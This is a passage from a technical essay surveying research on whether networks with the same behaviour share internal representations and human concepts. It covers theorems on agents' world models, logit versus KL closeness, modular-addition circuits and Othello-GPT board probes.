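Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, so the theorem assumes a little shared ontology. A natural latent may also not exist, since an exact one requires a quantity that X₁ and X₂ each determine on their own and that accounts for their whole connection. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90 per cent of the time. The only quantity that each determines exactly is a constant, which explains none of the connection and so misses the mediation condition by 0.53 bits. Using X₁ itself as the latent satisfies that condition, but X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Many ordinary concepts may be like this, with each piece of evidence indicating them only imperfectly.

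A function can also exist without being easy to compute. If Alice remembers two large primes and Bob remembers their product, each memory determines the other, but multiplying is far easier than factoring. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle" and leave the agents to work out which words go with which latents.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions is hard to relax. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is the average evidence, in bits, that data from one distribution provide against the other. The post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their distributions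 are therefore only about 50 bits apart. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit string, and Bob's is empty. Each latent is natural under its owner's distribution to within about a billionth of a bit.

One reader of the post replied that this may be the right result, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Saying that Alice and Bob nearly agree is also odd, because a single use of the channel would show that one of them is wrong. The post suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here. It also proposes building the latents by a resampling procedure. This allows a general bound, but the bound is weak and worsens as the number of observed variables grows.

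### Models recovered from competent behaviour

Alice and Bob are assumed to have models. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a network trained only to act well must also have one if it copes with enough changes to its environment. Their agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, whose value depends on several variables. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct a causal model of the environment, showing which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities.

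For example, suppose an agent must decide whether to wear boots. It scores 1 for wearing them on a wet lawn or leaving them off on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know the probability *p* that turning on the sprinkler wets the lawn. She tells the agent that someone will turn on the sprinkler with probability *q*, and will otherwise make sure the lawn is dry. The lawn will then be wet with probability *pq*, so the best decision changes when *pq* passes one half. If the agent starts wearing boots at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8. The observer can find the probability that the lawn is wet with the sprinkler off in the same way, except that the alternative is now to make sure the lawn is wet. If the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler influences the lawn.

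The proof holds only under demanding conditions. The agent has to adapt to changes in every variable in the environment, and to random mixtures of those changes. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine how good that decision is, which rules out most control problems. The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities, and the proof excludes a vanishingly small set of finely tuned environments. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decision, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstructed model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

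The observer already knows how the agent is scored and describes every change in terms of sprinklers and lawns. Richens and Everitt also take the variables and the scoring rule as given. Their theorem therefore implies that a capable agent's decisions carry the information in the causal model, but it doesn't show whether the agent divides the scene into a sprinkler and a lawn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this notion of a robustly capable agent in an impossibility theorem about training agents to report what they know.

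Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability *P*, and the agent must choose whether to aim for the door to open at most *k* times in the next hundred pulls or more than *k* times. Its first action shows which it has chosen. A good agent picks "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. If it switches near *k* = 30, *P* is about 0.3.

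To allow for imperfect agents, they suppose that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The error in the estimate of *P* is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When *P* is 0.3 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most about 0.065 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.0065 for goals with 10,001. An agent that does only half as well as possible can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The relative error can be large for rare events, so the agent may know little about them. If the agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect behaviour gives no useful bound on any probability. Such an agent may need to know which of two levers is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either is to open it.

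Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals, so the result may hold under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that the agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

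Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's behaviour. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. Whoever sets the goals also determines the states in the reconstructed model. For a number-scrabble player, goals stated in digits would produce a model of digits, and the same goals stated in cells would produce a model of cells, regardless of which the player uses.

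### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

Both theorems use an agent's choices across a very wide range of changes or goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer can infer from a narrower range. They assume that the agent has a causal model, picks the action with the best expected result according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. They also assume that the agent and the observer use the same variables, so any remaining uncertainty does not come from a difference in ontology.

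In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better of two levels. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything anyone could observe in ordinary patients, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. They give these success rates:

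| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ only about patients whose blood pressure would have been worse without the drug. Nobody has observed those patients with better blood pressure, so the data cannot favour either model. Two AI systems, one with each model, will behave the same until they have to choose a treatment for patients on the drug. The system with the first model will then choose treatment 1, and the system with the second will choose treatment 0.

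Behaviour still gives some information. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition, calculable from the observed data, for when an observer can rule out at least one decision in the new environment. The observer can narrow the possibilities further after seeing the agent act competently in other environments. But if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed without learning how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

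Some questions about the agent's model remain open however the agent behaves in the observed environment. One definition of fairness depends on whether a decision would have had the same value for a person if they had belonged to a different group. The answers that the agent's model could imply always span the full scale from 0 to 1, so an observer can't conclude from behaviour that the model treats the decision as unfair, or even as close to fair. Observed success rates do, however, place bounds on how much harm the model attributes to a decision.

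These results are compatible with the theorems about world models, and some of the same researchers proved both. An agent that reliably made the best choice after every change to blood pressure would have to distinguish between the two medical models, and its choices would show which one it had. But someone who has watched it only with ordinary patients has no evidence that it would choose well for patients on the drug. People usually have records from only a limited set of conditions, so their situation is closer to the one Bellot and colleagues describe.

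### When output probabilities fix the last layer

A neural network usually gives more information than a single choice, since it assigns a probability to every possible output. Many language models and image classifiers calculate these probabilities in the same way. For an input *x*, the network produces a list of *M* numbers, *f*(*x*), called an embedding. It also has a list of *M* numbers, *g*(*y*), for each possible output *y*, such as each possible next word. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, or logit, for each output, then turns the scores into probabilities:

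*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*′.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established result about such networks. Suppose two of them have embeddings of the same length *M* and give exactly the same probability to every output on every input. In the first network, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an output *y* and a reference output *y*₀ is *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)), and it must equal the corresponding quantity in the second network. Repeating this for *M* suitable outputs gives *M* linear equations. Solving them gives *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where *f*′ is the second network's embedding and the matrix *A* is the same for every input.

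This requires "diversity", meaning that the embeddings and the differences between output lists each span all *M* dimensions. This condition is mild for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words and embeddings of a few thousand numbers. The networks can otherwise differ in architecture and number of layers.

An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or skew a space, so individual numbers in the two embeddings need not correspond, and distances between inputs may differ. But if a linear probe can read a human concept from one embedding, another linear probe can read it equally well from the other. For this layer, exactly equal probabilities therefore guarantee that linear probes can read the same concepts from both networks.

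Separately trained networks almost never give exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only close. They constructed pairs of networks whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose embeddings are far from being linear transformations of each other. The two networks in each pair have the same clusters of embeddings, arranged differently. Making the output lists larger concentrates nearly all the probability on the same output in both networks. In a simulation, increasing the length of the output lists from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear relatedness that equals 1 for a perfect linear match never rose above 0.001.

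This happens because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outputs, while the geometry of the embeddings depends on them heavily. Suppose two networks both assign "cat" nearly all the probability for a picture. One gives "dog" a probability of one in 100,000 and "truck" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The divergence between the networks is only about 0.0001 bits. But the linear equations use the ratio of "dog" to "truck", which is 10,000 to 1 in the first network and 1 to 10,000 in the second.

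To look for the effect in trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier with embeddings of only two numbers. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but scored only 0.55 for linear relatedness. However, their predicted probabilities were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment is therefore evidence that equally good networks can arrange their concepts differently, but weaker evidence that networks with nearly identical predictions do. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks produced closer distributions and more similar embeddings, so the mismatches that the theorem allows may be less common in large networks.

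Measuring closeness by the distance between logits restores the guarantee, because it counts differences between improbable outputs in full. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that if two models' logits are close enough, their embeddings are nearly linearly related. KL divergence gives a similar guarantee if every output has at least some minimum probability, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 50,000 possible outputs, the bound on the squared logit distance is more than 20 million times the divergence, even with the highest possible minimum.

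The choice of measure matters in distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on artificial data and images, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match logits had embeddings more similar to their teachers' than students trained on KL divergence did. On images labelled with visual attributes, the logit-trained students also kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher, while probes recovered those attributes very poorly from the KL-trained students. A student can therefore imitate a teacher's predictions and still lose human concepts that were easy to find in the teacher.

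These guarantees cover only the last layer before the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe proving anything similar about earlier layers as an open problem. If Ana and Ben were networks that met the theorem's conditions and made identical predictions for every position, with the same probability for each digit, their last layers would be the same up to a linear map. One network could still have computed that layer by adding digits, and the other by looking along lines.

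## Small networks that compute the same function in different ways

Theorems about networks that make the same predictions constrain the last layer but not the earlier ones. The earlier layers are easiest to study in small networks, where researchers can hold the function fixed, vary the internals, and compare the results.

### Changing the hidden layer without changing the output

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed about the simplest network that has an inside. It multiplies a list of input numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*₁ to get a hidden layer *h*, then multiplies *h* by a second table *W*₂ to get the output, so *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Now take any invertible matrix *Q*, and replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The hidden layer changes from *h* to *Qh*, but the output is

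*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

which is the same as before for every possible input.

Suppose the hidden layer has two units, and inputs A, B and C produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). C is equally far from A and B. Let *Q* multiply the second unit's activation by 10, so that *Q*⁻¹ divides its output weights by 10. The activations become (1, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 10), and C is now ten times as far from A as from B. Someone who measured similarity by distance would conclude that the network now treats C as a kind of B, although its outputs have not changed.

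A linear probe can undo *Q*, so this is only a change of encoding. But Braun and colleagues show that networks solving the same task can also differ in the information they keep. A task often depends on only some features of its inputs, and the hidden layer may either drop the irrelevant features or keep them while the output weights cancel them. A probe for an irrelevant feature would then succeed on a network that keeps it and fail on one that drops it, even if the two gave identical outputs on every training input. For a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that gave a perfect solution while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, traced the outline of an elephant.

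This raises the question of why real networks don't look equally arbitrary. One possible reason is robustness to noise in the weights, which depends on how the product *W*₂*W*₁ is split between the two layers. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs depend only on the product, so they can't explain it. To see the effect of noise in the weights, suppose a network with one hidden unit has to multiply its input by 4. Weights of 2 and 2 do this, and so do weights of 40 and 0.1. If each weight has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, each error's effect on the output is scaled by the other weight. For an input of 1, the variance of the output is about 0.08 with the equal weights and 16 with the unequal ones.

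Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with the total squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights. The solutions that minimise this sum can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer and in how they treat kinds of input absent from training, so the training data determine how similar any two items are inside the network. In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. Braun and colleagues call such representations "task-specific". They suggest that a preference for robust or small weights may explain why brains and artificial networks sometimes resemble each other, but they don't think shared function alone is reason to expect this.

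The proofs cover only linear networks, but nonlinear networks can also keep the same outputs when their internal activations change. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, but this shows agreement only on the top answer for the tested inputs. Other changes preserve the output exactly on every input, such as duplicating a hidden unit and halving the output weights of both copies. Networks altered in this way lost accuracy sooner than the originals when noise disturbed their weights.

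### Laakso and Cottrell's answer to Fodor and Lepore

Distances between internal states were already central to a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a network's state depends on its position in the space of possible activations, where states with similar meanings lie close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that two people, or two networks, have different numbers of units and different connections. To say that a concept occupies the same position in both, we must first know that the dimensions of the two spaces mean the same thing, which leaves the original problem of shared meaning unsolved.

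Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks can be compared without matching their dimensions. A researcher can give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. This works even if the networks have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either network's space of hidden states does not change the correlation.

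They tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the same light readings as 12 decimals, as 96 binary digits, or as 60 numbers that marked each reading's place on a scale. After training, the distances in networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 for every pair of encodings. This is unsurprising for the decimal and scale encodings, whose distances were nearly identical before training. The binary encoding is better evidence, because its distances had correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other two. The number of hidden units also made little difference. In a second experiment, networks with between 3 and 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 when they shared an encoding.

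A fourth species received only each sample's serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order. Its hidden states matched those of the other species less well, and in the second experiment their correlation with those of networks that received light readings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. This species also had the most different inputs, so the evidence for agreement is weakest where the encodings are least alike.

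The method answers the objection that such spaces can't be compared until someone has interpreted their dimensions. But matching distances may not amount to shared meaning. All these networks learned the same five labels, and a network that separates five colours will tend to put samples of one colour close together, so some of the correlation follows from the shared behaviour. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind can also lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Different distances don't imply different functions, either. In the example of A, B and C, the distances before and after the stretch correlate at only 0.5, although the network computes the same function.

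### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper contrast by comparing two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Kumar and colleagues then gave a second network of equivalent architecture random weights and trained it to draw the skull by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The two pictures are effectively identical, so the networks return matching colours for every pixel, which covers every input in the task.

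Each input is a position in the picture, so we can also draw what each hidden unit computes as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden units compute irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this network's representation "fractured", because separate parts of the network draw the two halves of the skull, and "entangled", because the parts that draw one feature interfere with others. They call the opposite ideal "unified" and "factored".

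The two networks differ most clearly when a single weight changes. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the gradient-trained network, Kumar and colleagues found that changing any weight distorted the skull in ways that meant nothing to a human viewer. They chose their printed examples to show each network at its best and published the rest.

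A network might seem disorderly only because its features don't line up with individual units, since the matrix *Q* can spread one feature over many units. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined the activations along a different set of axes, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the other network's did not. So a simple rotation is unlikely to explain the apparent disorder, though a more complicated description might still reveal order.

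*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets such pairs as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. The difference could matter because two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to the same further training. In an example from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, a network computes the absolute value |*x*| as a single symmetric quantity and multiplies it by one weight, *k*. Raising *k* from 1 to 1.2 raises the output to 2.4 for both 2 and −2. If the network instead has a separate weight for each side, raising the right-hand one changes only the output for 2. Lehman and Stanley retrained networks on positive inputs only, repeatedly changing the slope and then changing it back. Hand-built symmetric networks kept far more of their accuracy on negative inputs than networks trained from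 scratch, provided each change of slope was small.

However, an orderly representation may still differ from the human one. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |*x*| is also part of a repeating triangle wave. A network organised around the wave would be just as orderly, but changing one of its weights might alter the wave's frequency. Outside that interval, its output would also differ from the absolute value a person had in mind.

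The skull comparison supports only limited conclusions about other networks. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two more Picbreeder images and with a more common type of unit, but each network drew only one picture. Training a network on one skull does little to make it learn what skulls have in common, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many might unify how it represents a skull's two halves. The two skull networks also differ in more than their training method. People chose the evolved network's ancestors, and symmetry appeared in that lineage long before anything resembled a skull.

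Gradient descent doesn't always produce disordered hidden units. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learned to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and they trained the first to make those activations easy to reconstruct. When the first network learned to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder this way, its hidden units were visibly more regular than those from ordinary training, and its output was nearly the same.

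### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained in more similar ways can also diverge. Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around after 58. There are only 3,481 pairs, so researchers can check every answer. Some networks had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes. In others, Zhong and colleagues fixed all the contributions to be equal. Both kinds could learn to add perfectly, often after arranging the numbers in circles.

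The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. A network stores positions as coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply coordinates to add the angles, and attention can do this multiplication.

The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. If 12 is at (1, 0) and the circle has a radius of 1, three pairs that add up to 1 give these midpoints:

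| Sum | Midpoint | Direction from centre | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° | 0.26 |
| 11 + 2 | (0.68, 0.18) | 15° | 0.71 |
| 7 + 6 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 195° | 0.97 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is a full turn plus 30°. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint, as if identifying a slice of pizza. It can do this with absolute values, without multiplying its inputs.

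This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers far apart on one are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

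The weakness also helps researchers tell the algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the score for the correct answer should fall as the two numbers move further apart on the circle, whereas in a clock network the distance should not affect the score. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where distance explains all the variation in those scores, to 1, where it explains none. The result was 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. The networks give the same answers but compute different scores for them, so theorems about exactly equal probabilities don't apply.

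Networks also learn solutions other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and no more than 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circles as a robust finding and cites seven studies that report them.

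### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm in different ways. They compare the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

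59 is prime, so it doesn't split into smaller factors like this, but circles with different spacings give an approximate version. On one circle in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, neighbouring numbers differ by 7. A unit that responds most strongly when the answer is 10 will respond almost as strongly to 3 and 17, and a little less to 55 and 24, roughly as a calendar puts the 3rd, 10th, 17th and 24th in one column. On another circle, neighbours differ by 20, so the numbers closest to 10 are 49 and 30, followed by 29 and 50. Neither circle is enough to identify the answer by itself, but 10 is the only number that ranks high on both.

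McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and they found this pattern in networks of several designs. Replacing the units' activity with fitted sine waves generally left accuracy intact, which is evidence that the networks use these waves to compute their answers. The researchers compare the differences between clocks and pizzas to the differences between two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

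In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, examined hundreds of networks, as well as two that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clocks had the same disc of midpoints as the pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the textbook clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. This is strong evidence against the original account of what the clock networks compute at that stage. It is compatible with the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores, because a network can process the same disc differently in later steps.

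They also studied a design that receives the two numbers side by side instead of blending them. Its first layer keeps both numbers' positions on the circle, which together form a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. They count this as the same family of solutions because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. But the flattening discards the order of the inputs. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is also the midpoint of 3 and 10, so a probe could recover which number came first from the torus but not from the disc.

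Whether these networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on the level of description, as Bechtel and Mundale argued about hunger in people and octopuses. The question is still meaningful, because McCracken and colleagues' description rules out both a table of 3,481 memorised sums and the method most people would use, which is to add normally and subtract 59 if the total is too large. It also lets one correctly predict how many circles a network will need, but predicting which sums will fail after someone removes a circle requires Zhong and colleagues' finer distinction. Even if all the networks share an algorithm, it is not the human one, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they share human concepts of the task.

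### From small networks to large models

Like the two button-and-lamp devices, the two skull networks show that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internal organisation, but we can't tell from them how often the organisation differs. Researchers chose these tasks because they could list every input and, for the skull, because they already had an orderly network for comparison. They can't list every input to a large language model, and they have no orderly version to compare it with.

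Large models may or may not compute the same function in similar ways. Training usually penalises large weights, which in Braun and colleagues' linear networks favours similarities shared across networks, but they note that a full analysis of nonlinear networks is infeasible even with two layers. More varied data might also force a model to reuse one mechanism where a small network can use several. However, Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes in width or attention could switch a network from one algorithm to another, even when the task was just adding two numbers.

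Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in the behaviour of language models. In three trials each, GPT-3 (2020) always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly, but always got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for counting things. The evidence differs from the skull example, in which neither version makes errors. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects were, which Kumar and colleagues note could mean either that it had acquired one general procedure or that its separate procedures now covered more cases.

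## What chess, Othello and Go networks represent

A short program can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves in Othello, chess or Go. Researchers can therefore compare what a network represents with known facts, even though they can't check it on every possible game, and even when it is far larger than the networks that add numbers on a circle. Chess and Go players have also spent centuries naming patterns and teaching them to one another, so researchers have a long list of human concepts to look for.

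### The Othello board as "mine" and "yours"

Othello players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "D3", and had to predict the next one. It never received a board, the disc colours or the rules.

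In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong in every layer. Probes with an extra layer of their own got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe with an extra layer might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network.

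Li and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the network. They changed its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the first linear probes had failed because of their labels. The researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified more than 99 per cent of squares correctly in the later layers, compared with about 75 per cent with the black and white labels.

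A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1:

| Player to move | Disc | *m* | *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | white |
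| White | mine | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

A linear probe can add *m* and *t* with any weights, but it can't multiply them. The values of *m* and the values of *t* each cancel out across the two black rows, and also across the two white rows. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for black discs as for white ones, so no threshold can separate the black rows from the white rows. The early results fit this explanation well. About 53 per cent of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76 per cent.

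The Othello network encodes familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. It represents the same squares and discs that people see, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white". People playing Othello also think about which discs are theirs. The network's encoding is arguably more convenient, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it refers to "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". If researchers had stopped at the first linear probes, they might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

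Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of the board by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged against the edited board. The network made about 2.7 errors per position without an intervention. Flipping a disc in the activations reduced this to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it to 0.02, so the network uses this information to predict moves.

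A probe might score well using only which squares players have used, since most of the board doesn't change from one move to the next. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by measuring how accurately a board on which no disc ever changes colour predicts the real one. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 per cent of the gap between that accuracy and a perfect score, so the activations must contain the results of captures. A player with no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't show passes, so after one the odd-numbered moves belong to the other player. Even then, 98.7 per cent of the network's predictions were legal.

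### General rules or many local ones

A person needs only one rule to update an Othello board, and it works for any square and any direction. After placing a disc, the player flips every unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another of their own discs. Othello-GPT reaches nearly the same boards, but much of its computation seems to consist of rules for particular places on the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that Lin and others identified in 2024. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does this whatever the colours of B4 and C4, and its contribution at D4 would be wrong if D4 were empty. Other parts of the network have to correct such mistakes.

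To find more of these rules, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activation with a decision tree that reaches each prediction through up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of 2,048 units. Many of these units respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal.

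Singh and colleagues then switched off the units associated with one such line and compared positions in which that line made the move legal with positions in which another line did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the first group and 0.8 per cent of the second. The units are fairly specific to their line, but in most positions the network still gave the move some probability without them, so Singh and colleagues conclude that it must have other ways of finding legal moves.

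The Othello network may predict some legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could recover all 64 squares with the first layer that contained the correct list of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the list sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler test may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both methods.

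Othello-GPT represents the same board state as a person, and largely the same legal moves, but it probably doesn't share the person's general concept of a capture. Someone who understands captures could play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, but rules tied to A4 and its neighbours would be no help on the new squares. Similarly, separate probes for A4 and B4 don't show that the network treats "mine" as the same property on both squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which a collection of independent probes ignores.

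### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

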